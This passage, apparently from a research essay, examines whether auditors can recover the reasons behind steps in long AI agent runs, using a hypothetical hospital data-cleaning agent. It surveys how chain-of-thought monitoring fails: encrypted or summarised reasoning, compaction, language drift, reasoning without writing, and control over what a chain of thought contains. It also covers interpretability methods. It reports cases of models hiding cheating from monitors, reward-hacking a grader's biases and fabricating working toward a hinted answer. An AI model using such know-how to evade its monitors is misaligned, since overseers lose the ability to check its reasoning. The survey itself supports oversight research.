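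However, a step can be essential and still have no advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression correctly every time. No single step changes its chance of success, but the answer may still depend on every one of them. They regard this as correct behaviour for a measure of what changed the model's course, but it is a serious gap for an auditor. A habit that the agent follows nearly every time will have little or no advantage, even when the whole result depends on it. Suppose the hospital agent would have deleted the incomplete records in 49 of 50 continuations from step 211, and the false result always followed from the deletion. The chance of the false result would be 98% before step 212 and 100% after it, so the deletion would have an advantage of only 0.02.

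The evidence also comes from a narrow setting. The models that wrote the reasoning had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading agents, and most of them ran with their long-reasoning mode switched off. The tasks were all mathematics problems or moral questions, and no model used tools or acted on anything outside its text. The judges were language models, so human experts might do better. These results show that steps that read alike can differ greatly in their effect, but they are weak evidence about how often this happens in long agent runs.

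Repeating the experiment on a 1,000-step plan, with fifty continuations from each step run to the end, would take about 25 million further steps. In the plan to reorganise the hospital's clinics, the continuations would also end leases and send messages to patients unless someone built a realistic simulation first.

### What companies remove before an auditor reads anything

OpenAI's researchers gave their monitors the original CoT. A hospital that pays for the same models can't do this, because OpenAI doesn't release the raw reasoning of the models it hosts, only a summary for developers who request one. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw CoT either. On the company's newer models, the reasoning field is empty by default, and the response includes an encrypted copy of the reasoning that only Anthropic can read. Developers can request a summary,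 which a different model writes.

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave customers its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. When OpenAI compared its own models with others, it used three that provide the full chain of thought, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the only one from Anthropic. Anthropic says that summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI's concerns include distillation, in which someone trains another model on the reasoning. An organisation that wants the original text can run an open model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return that text.

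A summary can leave out a doubt that was in the raw reasoning, such as a remark at step 212 that the agent hadn't checked whether the gaps were clerical. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but the model that writes them has to select those ideas. Du and colleagues' judges did poorly at a similar task, even with the full text.

Compaction can later remove the rationale for a step. Some harnesses compact a long history into a plain summary that an auditor can read. OpenAI's compaction service instead produces an encrypted item that carries important state and reasoning into the next stretch of the run, and OpenAI describes this item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". According to OpenAI documentation that a forum user quotes in the thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, the service keeps the user's messages word for word but replaces the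 agent's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with the encrypted item. OpenAI's *Compaction* adds that the new history can include some items from the old one.

The harness can save the tool calls and results so that an auditor can still see what the agent did. But after compaction, the agent works from a version of its history that the auditor can't inspect. If the reason for the deletion is lost at step 500, nobody outside the company can tell. The 13-million-token research run went through eight compactions, and a loss at any of them could have affected everything that followed. Published measurements of how often compaction loses the reason for a decision are hard to find.

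Reasoning can also be lost between turns. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 began each new turn without the reasoning from earlier turns. If the hospital manager had asked such an agent the next day why it dropped the records, the agent would have had its old messages and commands but not the reasoning behind them. It would have had to reconstruct its reasons, much as an outsider reading the log would. Newer models keep earlier reasoning by default where it is available, but lose it if the hospital switches to a different family of models.

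The hospital could tell the agent to explain each important decision in its ordinary messages, which the harness can save in full. Several Claude models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning, but a short note on why the agent deleted some records is a more ordinary request. Korbak and colleagues point out a weakness that applies to such notes, which is that training rewards models for making the text they write for users look helpful and harmless. When OpenAI asked a model follow-up questions, its replies likewise revealed less than the reasoning behind them. A note at step 212 would still be useful if it described the deleted records, whatever reason the agent gave.

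## Reasoning that is unreadable or never written down

Even if the hospital could get the agent's original chain of thought (CoT), complete and unencrypted, some of the reasoning might still be missing. Opaque reasoning affects what a model does, but nobody can read it in the model's text, because the model garbled it, omitted it or never wrote it down. The more opaque reasoning there is, the stronger the support for the premise that written reasoning doesn't reliably supply a plan's rationale.

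Opaque reasoning has at least four causes. Each would look different at step 212 of the hospital plan, where the agent drops the incomplete records.

| Cause | What the auditor might find at step 212 |
|---|---|
| The judgement has no short form in words | "These gaps look clerical", and nothing more the agent could usefully add |
| Training has changed how the model uses language | A note in private shorthand, or in ordinary words with new meanings |
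| The model can reach the decision without writing | The delete command alone |
| The model passes vectors (lists of numbers) from step to step instead of words | No readable reasoning, even if the decision took a lot of it |

### Judgements with no short explanation

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had a readable part and an unreadable part. Its tree search explored sequences of moves, which a Go player can replay on a board. Neural networks guided which moves it explored and estimated how likely each position was to lead to a win. Each estimate is a single number that depends on millions of learned values, and nobody can trace it back to particular games. AlphaGo could display a few sequences that turn out well for its chosen move, but they would explain little, because the search had favoured them based on the networks' outputs.

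Human experts also have trouble explaining their judgements. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why. If a manager insists on a reason, she will probably give one, but disproving it may not change her mind, because her judgement never depended on it.

The hospital agent learned from text and code in which blank fields are usually clerical slips. It may treat these gaps as clerical without having an argument it could write down. Asking it for a fuller explanation could just produce a more persuasive one. The most useful note would be something like "gaps like these are usually clerical, and I haven't checked these", which would give an auditor a reason to compare the patients with missing fields to the rest.

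### How reinforcement learning changes a model's language

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Often a program checks only the final answer, so the reward doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads. A model could start using "clean" to mean "delete" without reducing its reward, as long as its answers stayed correct.

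Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turned this idea into a definition and several proofs. Let *P* be the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and let π be the model's distribution. For a prompt *x*, they define language drift as

drift(π) = the average over *x* of KL(*P*(·|*x*) ‖ π(·|*x*))

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and grows as the model gives less probability to things people would write. Sullivan and Koller prove that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, can produce only limited drift because the examples constrain the model. Reinforcement learning on final answers has no such limit. This shows that drift is possible, but they add that reinforcement learning doesn't by itself cause it.

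Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers must accept more drift to keep advancing. The proof doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because their definition of drift counts changes in the answers as well as in the reasoning. Suppose people all write the same working for a problem, after which 90% answer 42 and 10% answer 41. A model that copies this working word for word has a drift of 1.06 if it answers 41 once in a million attempts, and 2.44 if it does so once in a trillion. The second figure is more than double the first for a slightly higher reward, but the working is equally readable in both cases. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can account for the drift in their proof, but reply that the words have changed meaning because they now lead to different answers. That may be true,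 but a change in meaning doesn't have to make the words unreadable.

Sullivan and Koller's experiments are better evidence about readability. They trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on school mathematics problems, five times by fine-tuning and five times by reinforcement learning. Three other small models then read part of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed the answer. A negative summary score means that text from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than text from fine-tuning. In comparisons of versions with similar accuracy, Llama scored −0.28, Gemma −0.18 and Qwen 0.01.

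Qwen may have avoided this drift because it had less to learn. Before training, it could already solve many of the problems but kept writing new ones after it had answered, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve problems they had mostly failed. Sullivan and Koller therefore suggest that drift is a side effect of learning tasks that are new to a model, which are the tasks developers most want to train on. Different runs of Llama and Gemma also drifted in different directions, so models with the same starting point and training problems had trouble following each other's text. A hospital therefore can't assume that a closely related model would read its agent's reasoning well.

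Only two small models showed the effect, on one set of problems, and their text was still far more readable than the worst examples from leading models. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that early reinforcement learning can also make a CoT easier to monitor, though this depends strongly on the training data and its diversity.

People who use agents have already seen mild drift away from plain English. Sullivan and Koller give an example of the style that users call "Claudish": "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." This means that only owners can merge. A programmer can work this out, but a hospital manager reading a thousand such lines would have more trouble.

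Pressure to be brief can have a similar result, since every token costs money. Roytburg and colleagues tested 84,000 pieces of reasoning and found that the most efficient models and the best-performing ones produced the text that helped weak readers least.

### Garbled reasoning and faulty servers

In extreme cases, the reasoning text stops making sense. Sullivan and Koller quote a passage of GPT-5's reasoning, taken from METR's evaluation, that includes the line "Ear illusions." DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, produced text that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. Penalising the mixture made the text more readable but lowered the model's performance.

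The best-known study of the problem, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), turned out to have a serious flaw. The study put 100 expert-level science questions to DeepSeek's later model R1, three times each, with the answer choices removed. GPT-4o then graded the reasoning, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read. The average score was 4.3, and 29.4% of the responses scored above 7. Many contained strings of unrelated words.

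R1 is an open model, so many companies host it. The researcher who writes as nostalgebraist suspected that Targon, the host Jose had used, was running it incorrectly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with a different host, Novita.

| | Jose's run (Targon) | Rerun (Novita) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
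| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response in the rerun scored above 5. On the questions where Jose's run had been least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Novita's higher accuracy makes it unlikely that its cleaner text came from a worse copy of the model. Jose agreed that faulty servers had contaminated the results and that the paper didn't support some of its conclusions.

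According to Sullivan and Koller, who don't mention the rerun, Jose found that performance fell considerably when the illegible parts were removed. This suggests that the garbled text was better than nothing, although the rerun suggests that it was worse than readable reasoning. Jose points out that a model which can use text that people can't read is still a concern, even if readable text would have helped it more. nostalgebraist suspects that Targon's gibberish had no use at all but didn't test this.

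The rerun doesn't affect the evidence about OpenAI's models, because OpenAI runs those itself. According to nostalgebraist, R1's reasoning is fluent throughout when the server works, while that of OpenAI's o3 soon becomes hard to follow on the same sort of question. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports difficulty reproducing this behaviour in open models and problems with using language models to detect it. Jose had also heard that the grader gave bad scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. So the clearest cases of garbling come from models that outsiders can't examine freely, and the usual way of counting such cases is unreliable.

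An auditor who finds nonsense at step 212 shouldn't assume that the agent is hiding something. If the hospital uses an open model, it can give the model the same problem on a different host, which takes little effort and may make the nonsense disappear.

### How much a model can work out without writing

Garbled text at least lets the auditor see that something is missing, but a model that never writes down its reasoning may leave only a clean, correct-looking command. A transformer's layers limit how many calculations it can do in sequence before it has to write something down. Researchers have been measuring how much useful work a model can do within that limit.

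Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses a version of METR's 50% time horizon in which the model must answer immediately, without a chain of thought. It estimates GPT-5.5's horizon at about three minutes, based on 43 benchmarks, and finds that the horizon of frontier models has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

GPT-6 Astra is far above that trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of eight minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. At one doubling a year, going from three minutes to between 15 and 40 would take 2.3 to 3.7 years. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected horizons to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but people were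 already arguing about Astra by September.

The UK AI Security Institute obtained a similar result on mathematics. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Institute's findings of 2 December, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best earlier model in the tests could only solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and Astra itself answers much faster.

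OpenAI's study of 10 November looked at where this ability comes from. One source is better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers measure progress at this stage by perplexity. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th of *N* tokens that actually appear, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing evenly among ten. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining reason better without a chain of thought. One plausible explanation is that much human writing states results without the steps that led to them, so a model that predicts such text well has to work out the results itself.

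In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the pseudonymous writer draganover (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and monitorability, and asks every leading company to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. A correlation across models can't show that perplexity alone is responsible, because newer models differ in many other ways. But if the link is causal, developers would find it hard to avoid, because lower perplexity is the main goal of pretraining, whereas they could in principle stop using a training method that garbles text.

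### Designs that pass vectors instead of words

OpenAI also found that some changes to a model's architecture improve reasoning without a CoT. One well-known change is looping, where a transformer runs some of its layers more than once before it picks the next token. Two passes through all the layers allow about twice as many sequential steps without any text. draganover cites a report in The Information that Astra is a looped transformer. Such a model can still write a CoT, and still needs one for hard enough problems, but it can do more computation between tokens.

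In a more radical design, the model reasons without words. After each step, it feeds the vector from its last layer back into its first layer instead of choosing a token. If a model has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token it writes can carry at most about 18 bits to the next step. A vector of 5,000 numbers stored at 16 bits each can hold up to 80,000 bits. The model could use this capacity to track several possibilities at once that it would otherwise have to choose between or write out one by one.

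This would severely limit what an auditor could check. If a model the size of Gemma 3 27B passed vectors through 1,000 steps before it wrote anything, the upper bound on its unwritten sequential operations would rise from about 11,700 to nearly 12 million. The model could then do hard reasoning without writing it down, and even a more skilled auditor would have no text of that reasoning to examine.

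### Control over what the text contains

A model might also write a CoT but leave something out of it when told to. OpenAI calls this ability CoT controllability. It is the second of the November study's two proxies, after reasoning without a CoT.

Eight months earlier, OpenAI had published a reassuring result in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Researchers took more than 13,000 tasks from existing tests and added an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write it only in lowercase letters. The 13 models they tested followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Models often noticed in their chain of thought that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, an academic paper on the same tests, adds that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like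 avoiding the word "chromosome" in its reasoning about a genetics problem only 5% of the time.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one small open model, OLMo-3-7B, during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. OpenAI concluded that this kind of control was unlikely to be a major risk for monitoring at the time, but acknowledged that nobody knew why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

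The November study found that reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. The OLMo result seems to contradict this, but it came from a single run of a small model trained only on mathematics. That training doesn't reward a model for following instructions about its reasoning, while a broader mix of tasks might teach it to follow instructions everywhere. The March study is therefore a fair description of the models of early 2026 but a poor guide to later ones. OpenAI calls both proxies imperfect, but bases its forecast of declining monitorability on them.

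Following an instruction about wording is also different from concealing a motive. OpenAI would have preferred to test models that pursue bad aims without being told to, but used instructions as a practical substitute. The hospital's agent had no bad aim and nothing to conceal, because it had judged the gaps to be clerical. For an auditor looking for honest mistakes, the growth of reasoning without a CoT is the more important of the two trends.

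### Training a model to write more informative reasoning

If training can damage the CoT, perhaps it can also repair it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its CoT helps predict its output. For each prompt, the model writes several CoTs, each with an output. The reward for one pair is

(1/length of the output) × [log *p*(output | its own CoT) − log(the average of *p*(output | CoT) over all the CoTs for that prompt)]

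Suppose there are four CoTs, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.2 after each of the others. The average is 0.35, so the term in square brackets is log(0.8/0.35), or 0.83. If the output were equally likely after all four, the term would be zero, because the CoT would add no information about the output beyond what is in the prompt.

A model could game the reward by inventing a private code that predicts its outputs perfectly but means nothing to people. Anwar and colleagues discourage this by penalising changes to the outputs that follow a given CoT, which makes the model less likely to give old words new meanings. They also concentrate the reward on the least informative 75% of CoTs. They train without a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular one.

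They tried the method on three models whose chains of thought (CoTs) had become less informative. The first test used GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to write shorter reasoning. A language model then scored the CoTs from 0 to 4, using a combination of Google DeepMind's legibility and coverage scales.

| Questions | Original score | Score after shortening | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
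|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics contest) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Here the method recovered at most about half the loss, and it did best on questions like those in the training set. Keeping most of the savings is still useful, because developers are more likely to adopt a repair that doesn't make the model much more expensive to run.

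The second test used a small model that had learned, under pressure from a monitor, to write reasoning that hid its failures on programming exercises. A separate monitor caught 1.4% of its cheating solutions before the repair and 37.4% afterwards, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty on private codes, the monitor caught 54.5% but raised false alarms in 20.1% of honest cases. When the model was rewarded just for longer reasoning, the monitor caught only 3.9%. In the third test, training on artificial documents had made the chain of thought less informative, and the method improved that model too. In models with undamaged chains of thought, the method made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning, and the reasoning affected the final answer more often.

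These results weaken the case that opaque reasoning will inevitably grow, but the reward has two limitations that matter for the hospital. First, a CoT can predict an action without giving the reason for it. "Now remove the rows with blank fields" predicts the delete command about as well as a paragraph on why the blanks seem clerical. Second, the reward gives a model little incentive to explain the things it nearly always does. If the agent would delete the records in 49 of 50 attempts whatever it wrote, the average probability of the command is already 0.98, and even a perfect explanation could add only log(1/0.98), or about 0.02, to the term in square brackets. Coverage scores did improve on exam questions, so the training teaches more than announcing the next action, but exam questions are very different from a 1,000-step analysis.

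### Choosing designs that need text

Developers could also avoid the designs that most reduce monitorability. Korbak and colleagues ask them to consider how their decisions affect it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies' development choices could easily leave them unable to monitor a CoT. It recommends that companies develop and publish standard evaluations of monitorability.

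Architecture is a good place to set a limit because a developer can calculate, before training a model, how much sequential work its design allows between readable tokens. But a company that declines a more capable design may lose customers to one that adopts it. The debate over Astra shows how weak a general appeal can be. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. A year later, safety researchers said that the company's new model did less of its reasoning in visible text.

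A limit on architecture also wouldn't stop better pretraining from improving what a model can do in a single pass, or put AlphaGo-like judgement into words. Customers have some choice, since they can accept the "monitorability tax" and run a smaller model that reasons at length.

### Forty minutes of reasoning in a plan that lasts days

A 40-minute problem is a small part of a plan that would take a person a working week, since five eight-hour days contain sixty 40-minute stretches. If a model could do only six minutes' worth of reasoning without writing, the same week would contain 400 six-minute stretches. Real work doesn't divide so neatly, but the comparison suggests that a model like Astra still couldn't work out a whole week's plan without writing, and that it could leave much longer gaps between the things it writes than a six-minute model could.

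The need for reliability makes the gaps shorter in practice. At its 50% horizon, a model is wrong half the time, so it would get all ten of ten independent problems of that size right only about once in 1,000 attempts. An agent that has to complete a long plan therefore does better if it writes its reasoning down, at least for the difficult parts. The tests also measure only what models can do when they aren't allowed to write, so they don't show how often an agent that is free to write leaves its reasoning unwritten.

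Much of a long plan also depends on facts from outside the model. The hospital agent has to open the records to find which fields are blank, and the harness logs both the request and the result. When the agent hands work to a sub-agent in ordinary text, the sub-agent receives only the conclusions the agent wrote down. So even if all the reasoning were opaque, the auditor could still see what the agent looked at, changed and passed on.

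The auditor loses the reasoning between those events. An analyst might need half an hour of thought to choose a statistical method for the readmission data. With earlier models, an auditor could expect to find much of that thinking in the CoT, because the model needed to write it to get the choice right. With Astra, the auditor has less reason to expect this and may find only a short note on the choice. The last section found that written reasoning was most trustworthy for intricate decisions, and a model can now make some of those decisions without writing anything down.

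The deletion at step 212 did not depend on this progress, because models with a six-minute limit could already make such a quick choice without writing anything. If the agent didn't record its assumption about the gaps, the only direct evidence of that assumption is in the model's internal activity when it wrote the delete command.

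## What interpretability can recover from inside the model

The fourth premise of the argument that length defeats oversight is that white-box methods do not yet supply a plan's rationale. These methods read or alter a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. The hospital agent wrote little about why it deleted 200 incomplete records at step 212, but anyone with the same model and the exact text can recompute the activations it produced as it wrote the command.

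A method that recovered the full rationale would reveal the goal the deletion served, such as a clean table for the statistical models, and the alternatives the agent weighed, perhaps estimating the missing values or asking the ward. It would also reveal the consequences the agent predicted (1,800 records and a fair comparison) and the belief it relied on, that the gaps were clerical. The agent may never have considered an alternative, and then even a perfect method would find none. The auditor would have to work out whether the agent had considered no alternatives or the method had missed them.

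### Testing for a property chosen in advance

The simplest white-box method is the linear probe. Researchers collect activations from examples that have some property and from examples that lack it. They fit a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that, for an activation *h*, the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Probes take little compute to run, and Jordan Taylor of UK AISI writes that developers are starting to use them in production. However, the Institute considers white-box methods as a whole too immature to replace other oversight.

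Researchers usually validate a probe on examples it hasn't seen. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the model may not be using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used rhyming couplets to test both whether the information was present and whether the model used it. They trained probes on activations from the end of the first line to predict the rhyme in the second, using more than ten model sizes across the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The probes predicted the rhyme in all three families, and the signal was stronger in larger models. Ma and Rui then used activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a different run and checks whether the output changes. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information the probes had found.

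A probe can therefore detect a belief or a predicted outcome only if someone has named it beforehand. To build a probe for "these gaps are clerical", the hospital would need examples where the model makes that assumption and examples where it doesn't. Anyone who suspected the assumption enough to do this could more quickly compare the deleted patients with the rest and find out whether the gaps are clerical.

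Even a correct detection would be ambiguous. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, writes that his probes detect the presence of concepts, not intent. A probe that detected "clerical error" at step 212 might mean that the agent was relying on the idea, or only that it had considered it. Probes can also go out of date. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further model training. The information was still in the model, and a simple mathematical correction restored the probes, but someone has to know it is needed.

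### Tracing how a model chose a word

Attribution graphs don't require a guess in advance. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used them to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has four stages:

1. The researchers train a more interpretable replacement for part of the model. It has 30 million features, which are artificial neurons that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or rabbits.
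2. For one prompt, software estimates how strongly the active features influenced each other and the next token. It adds "error nodes" for whatever the replacement failed to reproduce.
3. The software removes the weak connections, and a person groups and names the features that remain.
4. The researchers suppress or boost those features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

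In the best-known example, Haiku had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise the line and look for a rhyme when it reached the end. The "rabbit" features also influenced an earlier word, "like", which set up the comparison with a starving rabbit.

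When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also injected the features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the original couplet, changing the features had an effect only at the line break.

The graph identifies a goal, an alternative and a word chosen to reach the goal, which is close to a complete rationale for one line of verse. In another case from Lindsey and colleagues, more relevant to auditing, the researchers gave the model a hint about the answer to a calculation it couldn't easily do. The graph indicated that the model had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value that would lead to the hinted answer. The written working presented this step as ordinary calculation, but the white-box method recovered its purpose.

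However, the method often fails. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or the 30 million features may not have included the right ones. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they warn that even these successes explain only a small fraction of what the model did.

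The original graphs also take the model's attention as given, so they don't explain why it drew on one earlier word instead of another. A later extension traces some of the reasons. The gap matters for agents because an auditor may need to know why an agent used one tool result and ignored another.

### Turning activations into sentences

The newest methods train a language model to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. These oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on auditing tests. An auditor could ask one why an agent is deleting particular records.

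Unfortunately, the question can influence the oracle's answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by as much as 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a response to a request about electronic locks, it gave a confident but made-up reason involving memorable brand names. If the auditor asked whether the agent thought the gaps were clerical, a "yes" might come from the question rather than from the agent's activations.

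The main subject of the same Anthropic paper is a method that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

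FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the activations)

FVE stands for "fraction of variance explained". A score of 0 means the autoencoder's reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation every time, and 1 means it is perfect. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases involves a tool call, so it resembles a step in an agent's run. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the autoencoder's text, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. The text referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that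 the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

The researchers checked this account with an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it later outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92. The log alone would have shown an auditor that the agent ignored a tool. The two methods together also revealed the belief behind that choice.

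Anthropic also tested whether autoencoders help find a hidden motive. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded it. This one aim produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and an AI auditor had to find the common cause. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without seeing the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% without one. The autoencoder helped, but most audits still failed. The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder read. The output of autoencoders for a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the aim that connected them.

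### Reconstruction as a test of truth

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that a verbaliser draws on information in the activations and doesn't make up its account entirely from the surrounding text. The researchers trained copies of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They then gave all the copies the same prompts, none of which contained the words. At positions where the text was identical, so that only the activations could reveal a copy's secret word, the verbaliser named the right word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time.

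A verbaliser can read real information and still get the explanation wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests only whether a description is enough to identify an activation. The reconstructor might recover the right activation from a sentence that misstates what the activation does, just as a cloakroom ticket identifies a coat without describing it.

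Dingeto tested individual claims in explanations from a published autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B. He replaced one specific claim at a time with a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It did for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The reconstruction held up when he paraphrased the explanations but failed when he masked their content words, which suggests that it depends mostly on their gist.

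The 2% is a lower bound because the test isn't very sensitive. In a separate check where Dingeto knew which topic was in the activation, reconstruction picked it out only 28% of the time. If the main test missed real dependence equally often, the true share would still be only around 7%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their autoencoders made many false claims about the text the model had read, such as quoting phrases that weren't there. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than details, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that unsupported details increased when autoencoders for Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models were trained by the standard method. It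 proposes a different training signal that limits this increase and keeps the explanations just as useful.

At step 212, the theme would probably be right, but the auditor could already tell from the delete command that the agent was cleaning data. The auditor needs to know what the agent took the gaps to be, and specific claims like that are the least reliable kind. Another difficulty, according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is that the verbaliser starts from the same base model as the model it describes and therefore shares its assumptions. If both have learned that blank fields are usually clerical slips, the verbaliser might write "clerical gaps" because of its own assumptions. Even if that explanation were true, it would be poor evidence about what happened at this step.

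The table sets the best published examples against the four parts of a rationale.

| Part of the rationale | Linear probe | Attribution graph | Activation-to-text method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Only if chosen in advance | Ending a line with "rabbit"; reaching a hinted answer | Exploiting a grader's biases |
| Alternatives | Only if chosen in advance | "Habit" as well as "rabbit" | An odd or an even number, in a test where the user asked for odd and the stated reward favoured even |
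| Predicted consequences | The coming rhyme | The word that will end the line | Which number would earn the reward |
| Beliefs | Only if chosen in advance | That Dallas is in Texas | That an English-speaking user's first language was Russian |

The Russian example shows how useful a method can be when nobody has to think of the right question first. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's text kept mentioning the user's supposed native language well before the reply began. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses.

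Every entry in the table comes from a short exchange or a single decision. None of these experiments recovered the reasons that connect hundreds of steps.

### Plans inside game-playing networks

The most direct evidence that researchers can read a whole plan from activations comes from games. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one sits on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible, and planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without being given a planning procedure or a model of how the game works. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

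The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe's output was one of four directions or "never". Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of the route the network will take. The map appeared before the network made the moves, and the network refined it with more computation.

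To test whether the network used this map, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. They altered the activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the longer route as the way to go. The network then usually took the longer route. The researchers had therefore read a plan in advance and changed the network's behaviour by editing it. This is much stronger evidence that the network used the map than a probe's accuracy alone.

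Research on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, went a step further and passed a network's ideas on to people. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, compared the lines of play the program preferred with the ones it rejected. For each concept, they looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations such that

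*v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻

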